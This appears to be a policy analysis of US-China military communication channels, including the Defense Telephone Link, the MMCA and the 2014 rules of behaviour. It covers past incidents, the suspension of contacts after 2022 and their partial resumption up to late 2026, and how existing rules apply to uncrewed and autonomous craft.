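This annex belongs to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014). Despite the memorandum's title, its original annexes cover only briefings on policy documents and invitations to watch exercises. The host should send these invitations at least eight weeks ahead. In November 2021, for example, officials used the memorandum to discuss the Pentagon's annual report on the PLA by video, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. and PRC Hold Working Level Meeting on DoD 2021 Annual Report*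 (2021).

Theatre commanders control the forces nearest to an incident, so calls between them could be very useful. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, from 2024, found no record of a theatre-level hotline between China and any other country. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their theatre commanders would talk. Six months later, a senior Pentagon official was still asking a Chinese general to arrange the calls, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2024). Admiral Paparo first spoke to General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, in September 2024.

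The other channels are the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, which dates from 2020. Both are meetings, so neither is a way to reach someone in an emergency. At the Talks, officials are supposed to review the year's notifications and every proposed call, including those that never took place.

At the MMCA meeting in Hawaii in November 2025, officers reviewed past encounters and assessed how well both sides had followed the 2014 rules, according to MP-IDSA's *China Military Digest November 2025* (2025). At an earlier round in Qingdao, an American major general who ran planning for the Indo-Pacific Command met a rear admiral from Chinese naval headquarters, Sim reported in *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*. Officers in such posts don't command the fleets, but they can pass lessons on to them.

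| Channel | How fast it can work | Use during an incident | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio between ships or aircraft, under the 2014 rules | Minutes | Warnings, manoeuvres, rescue | The captain or pilot, within standing orders |
| Defense Telephone Link | Hours at best; a reply can take a day | Explaining intentions, holding back other forces | US: usually the defence secretary or the top general. China: the political leadership |
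| Theatre commanders' calls | Weeks or months so far | Moving nearby forces apart | US: the commander, with the Pentagon's agreement. China: the political leadership |
| Notification memorandum | Weeks | None, apart from its annex on the telephone link | The two defence ministries |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | Months or years between meetings | None; it works on procedures | Both defence establishments |
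| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | About a year between meetings | None; they review past calls | Both defence establishments |
| MMCA | About two meetings a year, plus special meetings if both sides agree | None; officers review encounters | Both defence establishments |

The last column describes practice as outsiders understand it. Neither government has published its internal rules for approving a call.

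### Why Beijing doesn't answer

An American defence secretary can try to ring Beijing within hours of an incident, and lower-ranking officers can make some decisions themselves. Freeman and McFarland (2026) wrote in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. A junior officer who spoke first could face accusations of foreign influence. The American Foreign Policy Council also attributes the silence to officials' fear of speaking without the Communist Party's approval. Even Dong Jun, who was defence minister when the Jamestown Foundation wrote, couldn't easily speed up the process because he had no seat on the Central Military Commission.

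Chinese officials and scholars also have substantive objections to hotlines, which they compare to seatbelts for speeding drivers. They argue that if Washington knows it can talk its way out of an accident, it may fly more surveillance missions close to China. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said the United States should not claim to want a hotline while "boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Wang Xue of Nanjing University has written that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve. Hu Bo of Peking University shares the worry that crisis management can be used to restrain China, but he has proposed a hotline between theatre commanders.

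The telephone link has worked at least once during a tense period. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not do so. According to Freeman and McFarland, unofficial meetings had helped by alerting the Pentagon to these fears.

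The Jamestown Foundation concludes from cases like this that Beijing answers when it fears escalation and stays silent when it doesn't. But an American commander would have made a serious mistake by taking silence as a sign of calm around Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin couldn't reach their counterparts then, while China was preparing to fire missiles into the waters around the island.

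### Three incidents

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan, an island province in southern China. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane, with 24 people aboard, landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and US officials urgently wanted to know what had happened to the crew.

Accounts differ on how long China took to respond. Freeman and McFarland report that the Chinese foreign ministry waited 12 hours before answering a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Pacific Forum says the delay lasted 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded all US forces in the Pacific, so inexperience with the PLA didn't cause the delay.

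The Defense Telephone Link didn't exist yet, and the presidents didn't use the line set up in 1998. Diplomats settled the matter. China released the crew after 11 days, once the United States had delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Officers discussed the collision at a special MMCA meeting in Guam that September, more than five months after it happened. The meeting was roughly what the MMCA's text provides for, but it came too late to help resolve the crisis.

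When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in December 2016, the US ship reached the Chinese crew by radio within minutes and asked for the drone back. The crew acknowledged the message and then ignored it, according to Freeman and McFarland. The Chinese captain either wouldn't or couldn't undo the seizure without orders. The telephone link was available by then, but Washington apparently didn't use it. Two days after the seizure, the Pentagon announced that China had agreed to return the drone.

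The Chinese military refused to talk after an American F-22 shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The balloon had crossed the United States. Austin tried to reach the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, on the crisis line within hours, but Wei declined, according to the Associated Press' *'It just rang'* (2023). China's ministry later said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Secretary of State Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich two weeks later, but the defence chiefs held no substantive talks until April 2024.

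Austin and Wei may have disagreed about what the line was for. The Americans thought it existed for incidents like this one. But they had already destroyed the balloon, so in Beijing's view a call couldn't prevent anything and might look like acceptance of the shootdown. Better equipment would not have changed the outcome of any of these incidents, because each time someone in China had the message and chose to wait, refuse or say nothing.

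### The MMCA and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In March 2009, five Chinese vessels crowded and blocked the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* in the South China Sea. *Incidents at Sea* (2009), from the Federation of American Scientists, called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) "evidently inadequate" for the dispute and recommended an agreement like the one Washington made with Moscow in 1972.

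That agreement grew out of dangerous encounters in the late 1960s, when American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach agreement, partly because they kept the work practical and out of politics, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

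| | US-Soviet agreement, 1972 | MMCA, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of officers at sea | Avoid collisions, keep out of the other navy's formations, don't simulate attacks, signal intentions | None |
| Duties after a collision | The navies exchange information through their attachés | None, though either side can ask for a special meeting |
| Regular review | Annual meeting | Annual meeting and working groups |
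| Legal status | Binding | Binding, but mainly a duty to arrange consultations |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (MMCA, 1998) says the two sides shall "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate, consultations". Officers may discuss communication procedures and ways to avoid accidents, but the agreement sets no procedures, so a captain who steers at another ship doesn't break it. Under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, an American admiral who complained about a Soviet captain could cite the article the captain had broken. The two navies also adopted their own code of signals in 1974, which the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5711.96C* (2008) still authorised for ships meeting the Russian navy.

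The 2014 rules closed part of this gap by giving American and Chinese officers written standards to discuss at MMCA meetings. The Watch, a US military magazine, quotes Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, as saying that China has resisted "codifying even basic rules of the road". His criticism is a little unfair, because China accepted the 2014 rules. But they are optional, and the two sides sometimes interpret them differently, as The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger* (2015) reported.

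The US Navy hasn't always wanted a separate incidents-at-sea agreement with China. When its chief was asked whether he needed one, he replied, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road" (quoted in Pedrozo, 2012, *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*). He meant the international collision regulations, which already bind both countries.

He had a point, because the 1972 agreement didn't prevent deliberate collisions either. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, because Moscow denied their right to be there. Most serious US-China encounters involve the same kind of disagreement. In describing the May 2026 MMCA meeting in Hawaii, the Chinese navy praised communication and then objected to American "close-in reconnaissance" (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*). A binding agreement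 would probably help prevent accidents but do much less to stop a captain ordered to get in the way. It would also need to cover more than navies, because some of the vessels around the Impeccable were trawlers and the 1972 rules were mostly written for warships and naval auxiliaries.

### Whether the rules cover craft without crews

The MMCA allows officers to discuss "activities undertaken by their respective maritime and air forces". A drone patrol is such an activity, so officers can discuss uncrewed craft without amending the agreement. But the agreement doesn't mention these craft or set rules for them.

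Under the 2014 memorandum, the collision regulations "apply to all vessels flagged by both Sides". A 50-metre drone ship flying the US flag would almost certainly count as a vessel, but it is less clear whether an underwater glider small enough for two people to lift would. In 2016 the two governments described one such glider differently. The Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel", which nobody else may board or take, while the Chinese defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships.

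The collision regulations are hard to apply to drone ships because they require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Cameras and microphones might satisfy this if an operator is watching the feed, but it's less clear whether software that classifies the images is keeping a lookout.

The 2015 air rules are even more clearly written for people. "Military aircrew" should avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", according to The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). The term "aircrew" could cover a remote pilot but not a program that flies the aircraft by itself. More importantly, pilots should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A human pilot weighs the mission against safety on the spot. With an autonomous aircraft, an engineer or a commander has to decide in advance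 how close it may fly to a Chinese fighter to get better pictures, and the other side never sees that limit.

Copying the 1972 agreement wouldn't solve this, because it defines aircraft as "manned" craft. None of the passages quoted here distinguishes a remotely steered vessel from one that sets its own course.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) has asked whether uncrewed systems could use standard signals or markings to show how autonomous they are, and how states might share the results of accidents. A light that means "no one is steering" would warn a frigate's captain not to expect an answer by radio. It would also show that the craft is easy to steal, so navies may not want to switch it on. Such rules could be added to the 2014 memorandum, which allows new annexes by mutual consent. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding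 the Rules of Behavior* (2015) supplement added the air rules this way, ten months after the original.

### A hypothetical collision, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, a US Navy drone ship is sailing 100 nautical miles south-east of Hainan at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday in August. A Chinese frigate has been following it since midnight. The drone ship suddenly turns left and the two collide. Two Chinese sailors are badly hurt and a third falls overboard. It is 8 a.m. on Monday at the Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii and 2 p.m. in Washington.

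The frigate immediately radios the drone ship. If the satellite link works, a remote operator can help the search for the missing sailor by replying through the drone ship's transmitter, stopping its engines and saying which way it will drift. If the link is down, nobody replies, and the frigate's captain can't know why.

By 3 a.m. both sides have reported to their superiors, and their accounts conflict. The drone ship's operator says he didn't order a turn. The frigate's captain says the drone ship rammed his frigate, and he has attached a towline to it. A US destroyer three hours away sets course for the scene.

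At 4 a.m. the Pentagon sends Beijing a written proposal for a call on the Defense Telephone Link. A crisis call needs no advance notice, but China's defense ministry has until 4 a.m. on Wednesday to reply. Paparo also wants to speak to the head of the Southern Theater Command, but his staff have no hotline to call. The US embassy tries the Chinese foreign ministry. If the embassy waits as long as Prueher did in 2001, by the shorter estimate, it will get an answer at about 4 p.m.

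The destroyer arrives at 6 a.m., before any of the senior channels are open, and this is probably the most dangerous moment. The destroyer's captain wants the drone ship back, while the frigate's captain has an injured crew and no orders to release it. They can use the radio and the 2014 rules to keep a safe distance and perhaps to search for the sailor together, but not to settle who keeps the drone ship. The destroyer's captain would lose little by waiting a few miles off, but officers in Washington who remember 2016 may not want to watch another tow.

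On Tuesday afternoon the diplomats might agree that China will tow the drone ship but not open it, and that the United States will send no more warships. A ministers' call, if Beijing accepts one, should ideally take place by 4 a.m. on Thursday. The ministers could personally assure each other that neither side planned the collision, and the call would give the Chinese minister something to report to Xi. MMCA officers would compare tracks and signals much later, at a special meeting or their next regular one, and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks might look at why the call took so long. The AI incident channel might be quicker, but no published document says it covers military craft.

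None of these arrangements would require the United States to reveal whether software chose the turn, what the software was instructed to do when another ship followed, or whether it had made the same turn in trials. China wouldn't have to say whether the frigate had jammed the satellite link or whether the frigate's decision-support system had advised the captain to hold his course. Both countries would have military reasons to keep quiet. The Americans might not even know whether software chose the turn, because the best record of it would be in a computer aboard the ship that the Chinese were towing away.

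A duty to disclose could start with a small addition to what the 1972 agreement already required, which was for the two navies to exchange information after a collision. A new annex could require the same exchange and also have the vessel's owner state whether a person ordered the manoeuvre, software chose it, or the owner does not know yet. Nobody could check the answer at first, and a navy that had misjudged the risk would be tempted to blame the software. But officers with their own radar tracks would have months to question the answer, which would make a false one harder to maintain. The MMCA also keeps the details of its consultations confidential between the two sides, so admitting a technical problem would be less embarrassing.

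The delay in replying is harder to fix. Christian Ruhl, a specialist on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, has suggested a text line that lets the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without formally answering it. This would suit the Chinese system fairly well, because a duty officer in Beijing could confirm receipt without speaking for the government. In the hypothetical case, the Pentagon would know a few minutes after 4 a.m. that someone had its message, and the destroyer's captain would have a better reason to wait.

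## Keeping military contacts open: suspension in 2022, resumption and the position in late 2026

A better telephone line helps only if both governments are willing to use it. China was mostly unwilling between August 2022 and November 2023, and it has refused some meetings and calls since then. By early December 2026 most of the military channels were open again, but officers discussing safety at sea had met much more regularly than ministers or top generals.

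### What Beijing cancelled in August 2022

Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022 and left the next day. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight measures in response. China cancelled three sets of military talks: those between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. It also suspended cooperation in five civilian fields, including climate change and drug control.

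China didn't withdraw from any military agreement. The MMCA and the 2014 rules of behaviour stayed in force, so captains had the same guidance for encounters at sea, but their superiors had no meeting at which to discuss those encounters afterwards. The list also left out the Defense Telephone Link and contacts between defence ministers. Austin met his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November.

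The break became much wider after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to hold talks with Austin in Singapore that June. Beijing first wanted Washington to lift the sanctions it had imposed on Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. During 2023 the PLA "largely denied, cancelled, and ignored" regular meetings and American requests to talk, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). Beijing never announced most of these refusals, so the August 2022 list understates the break.

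Part of the gap in face-to-face talks predated Pelosi's visit, because the pandemic had already moved such talks onto video or stopped them. Kuramitsu reported that the policy talks that resumed in January 2024 were the first formal in-person meeting between the two militaries since January 2020.

### What Woodside restored

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the three cancelled sets of talks and high-level military communication. The two countries' top generals, Brown and Liu, spoke five weeks later, on 21 December. The policy talks followed on 8 and 9 January 2024 and covered Ukraine, North Korea and the South China Sea. MMCA officers met again in April.

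The defence ministers and theatre commanders took longer to resume contact. Austin and the new Chinese minister, Dong Jun, spoke by video in April and met in Singapore on 31 May. Admiral Paparo and General Wu held their first video call in September, ten months after the Woodside summit, and Wu then attended a conference that Paparo hosted in Hawaii.

By that autumn the two militaries were meeting more often than they had for years. They held a second round of policy talks in Beijing on 14 and 15 September, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). In October the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met for the second time and discussed how to increase contact when tension is high. The U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025)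 also lists a new working group on terms and translations, which first met in June 2024. (The Trump administration has called the Pentagon the Department of War since September 2025.)

When Sullivan visited Beijing that August, he met General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Zhang outranked Dong, the defence minister, as The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw* pointed out.

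In November 2024, Dong declined to meet Austin when both were in Laos for a regional conference. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in a year. China's defence ministry blamed US actions over Taiwan. The PLA also didn't agree to a call that Brown had requested. The U.S. Department of War report describes his request as "denied" in one passage and "ignored" in another. The difference matters in a crisis, because a caller who is refused at least knows that somebody received the message.

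MMCA officers still held a working group and their annual meeting that month. Beijing had refused the most publicized contacts but kept the one in which officers compare tracks and radio calls.

### The halt to arms control talks in July 2024

Beijing has treated the arms control talks, which diplomats lead, much like the military channels. After the round in Washington in November 2023, American officials waited for a second one, but on 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions about holding it. Its spokesperson, Lin Jian, said US arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere and that Washington was entirely responsible. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in making arms control depend on other disputes.

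China gave up very little by suspending the talks. In the first round, the US side had asked about China's growing nuclear forces and proposed ways to reduce risk, but had got few answers. The suspension let Beijing protest about Taiwan and avoid those questions at the same time, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

Some cooperation on nuclear risk continued after the halt. In September 2024 China test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon confirmed that Beijing had given it some advance notice. No further round of the bilateral arms control talks is publicly known.

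### Contacts under Trump, from April 2025

The MMCA working group's meeting in April 2025 was the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term, according to Reuters. The two countries were raising tariffs on each other that month, so a trade war alone wasn't enough to make Beijing cancel the meeting.

The ministers, Hegseth and Dong, did not speak until September 2025, when they held a video call. They met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, and Hegseth announced afterwards that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate any problems", according to The Watch. The two militaries already had a telephone link, a crisis working group and the MMCA, although Hegseth made the channels sound new.

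Most of the other recorded contacts up to December 2026 were scheduled meetings. MMCA officers met in Honolulu from 18 to 20 November 2025, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) announced. The nineteenth round of policy talks took place in Washington on 15 and 16 December, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). MMCA officers met again in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They have held six rounds since April 2024, about one every six months.

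At the crisis working group on 2 and 3 November 2026, Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a bureau in the PLA's foreign affairs office. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relayed the Pentagon's account. The Pentagon calls the group annual, but it has met only four times since 2020. Wang's rank suggests he could help draft a procedure but would need approval from much more senior officials to adopt it.

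| Channel | After Pelosi's visit | First contact after the break | Latest confirmed meeting or call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministers | Not cancelled, but no substantive talks after the balloon incident | April 2024, by video | 31 October 2025, Kuala Lumpur |
| Top generals | Not on the list, but calls went unanswered | 21 December 2023, by video | 21 December 2023; no later call is known |
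| Theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024, by video | Late August 2026, Canada |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | 8–9 January 2024 | 15–16 December 2025, Washington |
| MMCA | Cancelled | April 2024 | 18–20 November 2026, Shanghai |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | Not on the list | October 2024 | 2–3 November 2026, Washington |
| Arms control talks (foreign ministries) | Already dormant | 6 November 2023 | 6 November 2023; China suspended them in July 2024 |

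Some reports date the theatre commanders' meeting in Canada to September 2026, probably because a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson described the trip on 4 September, as Global Times reported. Hegseth was in Beijing with Trump in May 2026, but no published account describes a separate meeting with Dong there.

### No public mention of AI

The published accounts of these military meetings don't mention AI. The American readout of the December 2025 policy talks lists strategic stability, crisis deconfliction and US interests in the region. The accounts of the crisis working group in November 2026 cover communication and miscalculation. Later that month, the two sides' descriptions of the Shanghai meeting covered unsafe encounters and the 2014 rules. The Pentagon's list of its 2024 contacts with the PLA doesn't include AI as a subject either.

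Officers may have discussed AI privately, since reviewing an encounter with a drone could easily raise the question of who or what was steering it. But a readout usually includes subjects that either side wants credit for raising, so AI probably wasn't a formal agenda item.

American attempts to discuss other sensitive technology suggest how the PLA might respond if military AI were raised. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2024 that the United States had tried to discuss China's nuclear build-up with the PLA and met "explicit refusal". He described space and cyber operations as a similar problem, according to the transcript in *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024). Contacts were at their fullest that year, so an open channel doesn't mean that the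 PLA will discuss every subject.

The working group on terms and translations might be an easier place to start. It is meant to help each side understand what the other means by key phrases in defence talks. It could discuss "human control" and "autonomous" without either delegation having to describe a weapon.

### Why Beijing suspends contacts

Chinese officials attribute suspensions to American behaviour. In August 2022 Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesperson, said that communication required sincerity and that Washington had crossed a line over Taiwan. On this view, holding routine talks after Pelosi's visit would have suggested that China could tolerate the visit. Cancelling the talks was also much safer than a military response, although China held large exercises around Taiwan as well.

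The Pentagon's 2025 report is more critical of this conduct, concluding that Beijing treats military contacts as a tool to "punish or reward" the United States and doesn't regard them as valuable in themselves. But it also says Beijing kept pushing for meetings in 2024 because they helped it judge American intentions and influence American behaviour. If so, China loses some of that insight and influence when it suspends contacts, which may be why it has often cancelled one channel and kept another.

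The Chinese concern that hotlines encourage more American surveillance also applies to safety rules, which make it less risky to operate close to China. If China wants surveillance flights to feel dangerous, it has a reason not to agree to such rules. This fits Ratner's description of Chinese intercepts, quoted in CNN's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*, as a "centralized campaign" to make the United States change its operations.

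This argument probably explains China's reluctance to accept stricter rules better than it explains the suspensions. The MMCA has been the steadiest channel since 2024, whereas Beijing would have cut it first and most often if it objected mainly to safety talks. Chinese officers can use MMCA meetings to object to reconnaissance flights in front of the people who plan them, so the meetings are useful to Beijing even if the flights continue.

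The timing fits the political explanation much better. Pelosi's visit came just before the 2022 cancellations, and arms sales to Taiwan were the stated reason for the July 2024 halt. But disputes over Taiwan don't always lead to a suspension. In December 2025, just after the policy talks, the Trump administration announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, one of the largest packages ever. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held exercises around the island, but MMCA officers still met the following May. Beijing may have wanted to protect Trump's planned visit.

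Other disputes have been less disruptive than Chinese statements might suggest. In a Washington speech in July 2026, reported by Robson in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, Ambassador Xie Feng named four "red lines": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Chinese officials often treat US chip controls as a matter of the right to development. Yet the Shanghai meeting opened on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington tightened those controls. An official planning a year of talks should worry most about an arms package for Taiwan or a senior American visit there, and should try to schedule ministers' meetings well away from either.

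Robson also quotes Paul Buchanan, a security analyst who thinks Trump's toughness on trade made cooperation possible, because "power respects power". But Hegseth and Dong first spoke in September 2025, after the two governments had paused their highest tariffs, so the easing of the trade war may have helped more than Trump's toughness.

### What the purges did to Chinese military diplomacy

American officials can also fail to get meetings because their Chinese counterparts have lost their jobs. Xi's campaign against corruption in the PLA removed at least 15 senior officers and defence-industry executives in the second half of 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Defense Official Briefs on 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). It has since brought down five of the six military members of the Central Military Commission.

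*From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) measures how this affected the PLA's foreign contacts. It uses US National Defense University data for 2002 to 2025 on meetings between senior PLA officers and foreign counterparts, exercises with foreign forces, and visits by Chinese navy ships to foreign ports.

| PLA activity with all foreign countries | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior-level meetings | 86 | 53 |
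| Senior-level meetings held abroad | 43 | 18 |
| Senior-level meetings held by Dong Jun | 57 | 43 |
| Meetings on the sidelines of larger conferences | 50 | 30 |
| Exercises with foreign forces | 29 or 30 | 25 |
| Port visits | 35 | 22 |

(The article gives both figures for exercises in 2024.)

Saunders and King attribute the fall in meetings almost entirely to the purges. Officers under investigation usually can't travel abroad or meet foreigners. Zhang Youxia held 18 senior meetings in 2023, nine in 2024 and only one in 2025, on a trip to Moscow. He Weidong, the other vice-chairman, disappeared from public view in March 2025. At the Xiangshan Forum, the PLA's annual conference in Beijing, four senior officers held 25 meetings in 2024, but in 2025 only Dong held meetings, 13 in all. Dong had met no foreign counterparts from January to March 2025, when he was reportedly under investigation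 himself.

The other two measures support this explanation. Exercises, which don't depend on a few senior men being free to travel, fell only slightly. Port visits fell by more than a third, but Saunders and King attribute that mainly to scheduling, such as when a hospital ship sailed. If Beijing had decided to reduce military diplomacy in general, exercises should have fallen further.

These figures cover the whole world, so they don't show how often the PLA met Americans. The record of ministers' contacts suggests that Washington lost less contact than most governments. Dong had two contacts with Austin in 2024 and two with Hegseth in 2025, while the PLA's senior meetings overall fell by 38%. Saunders and King include the United States among the countries the PLA prioritized. The dataset also counts only senior officers, so it probably leaves out the MMCA rounds, which the purges don't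 seem to have disrupted.

Purges in Beijing may have slowed the recovery of military contacts. The Diplomat points out that the bad months of 2023 coincided with the dismissal of both the foreign minister and the defence minister. Purges can't explain the original suspension, though, because Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022, a year before the wave of dismissals began.

The purge affected the United States most in January 2026, when it reached both Zhang, whom Sullivan had met, and Liu Zhenli, who had spoken to Brown. Washington lost the two most senior PLA officers it had talked to since Woodside, and Liu had been the natural counterpart of the top American general. When the article appeared in July 2026, Xi had not named a replacement for Liu on the Commission. Saunders and King expect senior meetings to remain few until Xi fills such posts permanently, probably by the Communist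 Party congress in autumn 2027. Until then, American officials might do better to do practical work through the MMCA and the crisis working group, whose Chinese members are too junior for one dismissal to stop the meetings.

### Whether contact made encounters safer

At a Pentagon briefing in October 2023, Ratner said there had been more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of US aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. Chinese pilots had flown too close or too fast, or released flares and chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300, according to an official account on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit.

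Close intercepts became less frequent soon afterwards. On 24 October 2023 a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. In early January 2024 two US defence officials told CNN that there had been no major incidents since. The Pentagon's December 2024 report confirmed that the PLA had reduced such intercepts since late 2023 compared with the previous two years, though its published summary gives no number for the later period.

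The B-52 incident happened three weeks before the Woodside summit and two months before Brown and Liu spoke, so the intercepts dropped off while nearly every channel was still closed. Contact therefore can't have caused the original fall, though it may have helped to keep the number down afterwards.

The most likely cause is a political decision in Beijing. Chinese leaders probably wanted a quiet few weeks before Xi flew to California, and if the intercepts were a centralised campaign, as Ratner believed, they could order an end to it. The same decision would explain why Beijing agreed to resume talks. If so, the talks resumed and the intercepts eased because relations had improved, and both changes could quickly reverse if relations got worse.

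Other explanations are possible but weaker. The Pentagon had published photographs and videos of the intercepts a week before the B-52 incident, and embarrassment might have had a delayed effect. China dismissed Li as defence minister on the day of that incident, but the minister doesn't command aircraft. The number of American flights could also have changed, and without that figure nobody can say whether each flight became safer.

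Part of the apparent drop may come from differences in how incidents were categorized. "Coercive and risky" is a broad category, and US officials stopped short of calling most of the intercepts "unsafe", a term they keep for the worst cases, according to an article carried by TEGNA, an American broadcasting company. The officials CNN cited were talking about unsafe and major incidents, so "180 before" is a broader count than "none after".

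In late 2024 Beijing was refusing calls and meetings with the most senior Americans, yet the Pentagon reported no new surge of intercepts that December. This is partial evidence that ministers' meetings matter less for air safety than officials on both sides imply. The period offers little evidence about the effect of the MMCA, because its meetings continued throughout.

Although flights became calmer for American crews, the same Pentagon report says the PLA continued unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces. Some of those allies, such as the Philippines, have defence treaties with the United States, so a collision with a Philippine ship could involve Washington almost as quickly as one with an American ship.

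CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* reports that Chinese activity near Taiwan also rose in 2025 as a whole. Between May and December, however, the monthly averages were slightly lower than in the same months of 2024, falling from 224 navy vessels to 218 and from 191 coast guard ships to 178. CSIS thinks this was probably a temporary adjustment and not a change in China's aims. The fall in navy vessels was only 3% and began months before Hegseth and Dong first spoke, so military talks are unlikely to explain it.

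Contact could still be useful, because hotlines and safety reviews are meant for accidents and misunderstandings, while intercept counts mostly measure what pilots do on orders. Nobody can count any collisions that talks have prevented. Officials defending the talks should therefore say that they might limit the damage from an accident, without claiming that they have made Chinese pilots behave better.

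### The claim that communication is "stronger than it has been in years"

In late July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, spoke at a Chinese embassy reception for the PLA's anniversary. Robson reported him as saying that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". In the official text, the U.S. Department of War's *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, Smith says this of the "military relationship", a broader and vaguer claim that is harder to disprove.

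Both versions are true compared with 2023, but when Smith spoke, the claim about communication was doubtful compared with 2024. In 2024 the two sides held two rounds of policy talks, two MMCA rounds, two contacts between defence ministers, a call between theatre commanders and a crisis working group. In the twelve months before his speech, they held as many MMCA rounds and ministers' contacts but only one round of policy talks. Theatre commanders hadn't spoken for almost two years. Dong, who met Austin at the Singapore defence conference in 2024, had since missed it two years running.

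Smith's examples were also fairly modest. He cited his meetings with Chinese officers in Washington, the annual policy talks, Hegseth's discussions with Dong, and meetings between Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and two Chinese diplomats. Neither diplomat could speak for the PLA. Smith said the Pentagon was repairing a "once-broken" channel, but most of the repair happened in 2024, under Biden. A month before Smith's remarks, participants at a conference of American and Chinese experts were still warning about "limited official communication", according to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *US China Report 2026* (2026). They were referring to relations in general, not only to the armed forces.

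The claim looks better supported in December than it did in July. Since the speech, the crisis working group and the MMCA have met, and Paparo has met General Yang. After Xi's state visit in September, Beijing revealed that the two militaries plan to conclude a memorandum. At the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, which should make it easier for PLA officers to work on them.

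The unfinished items are the ones that would matter most in a crisis. In November the South China Morning Post reported slow progress on the memorandum, which it describes as covering accident prevention, amid differing views within the US administration. The Korea Times relayed the report in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Washington, which usually complains about Chinese delay, may therefore be partly responsible for this one.

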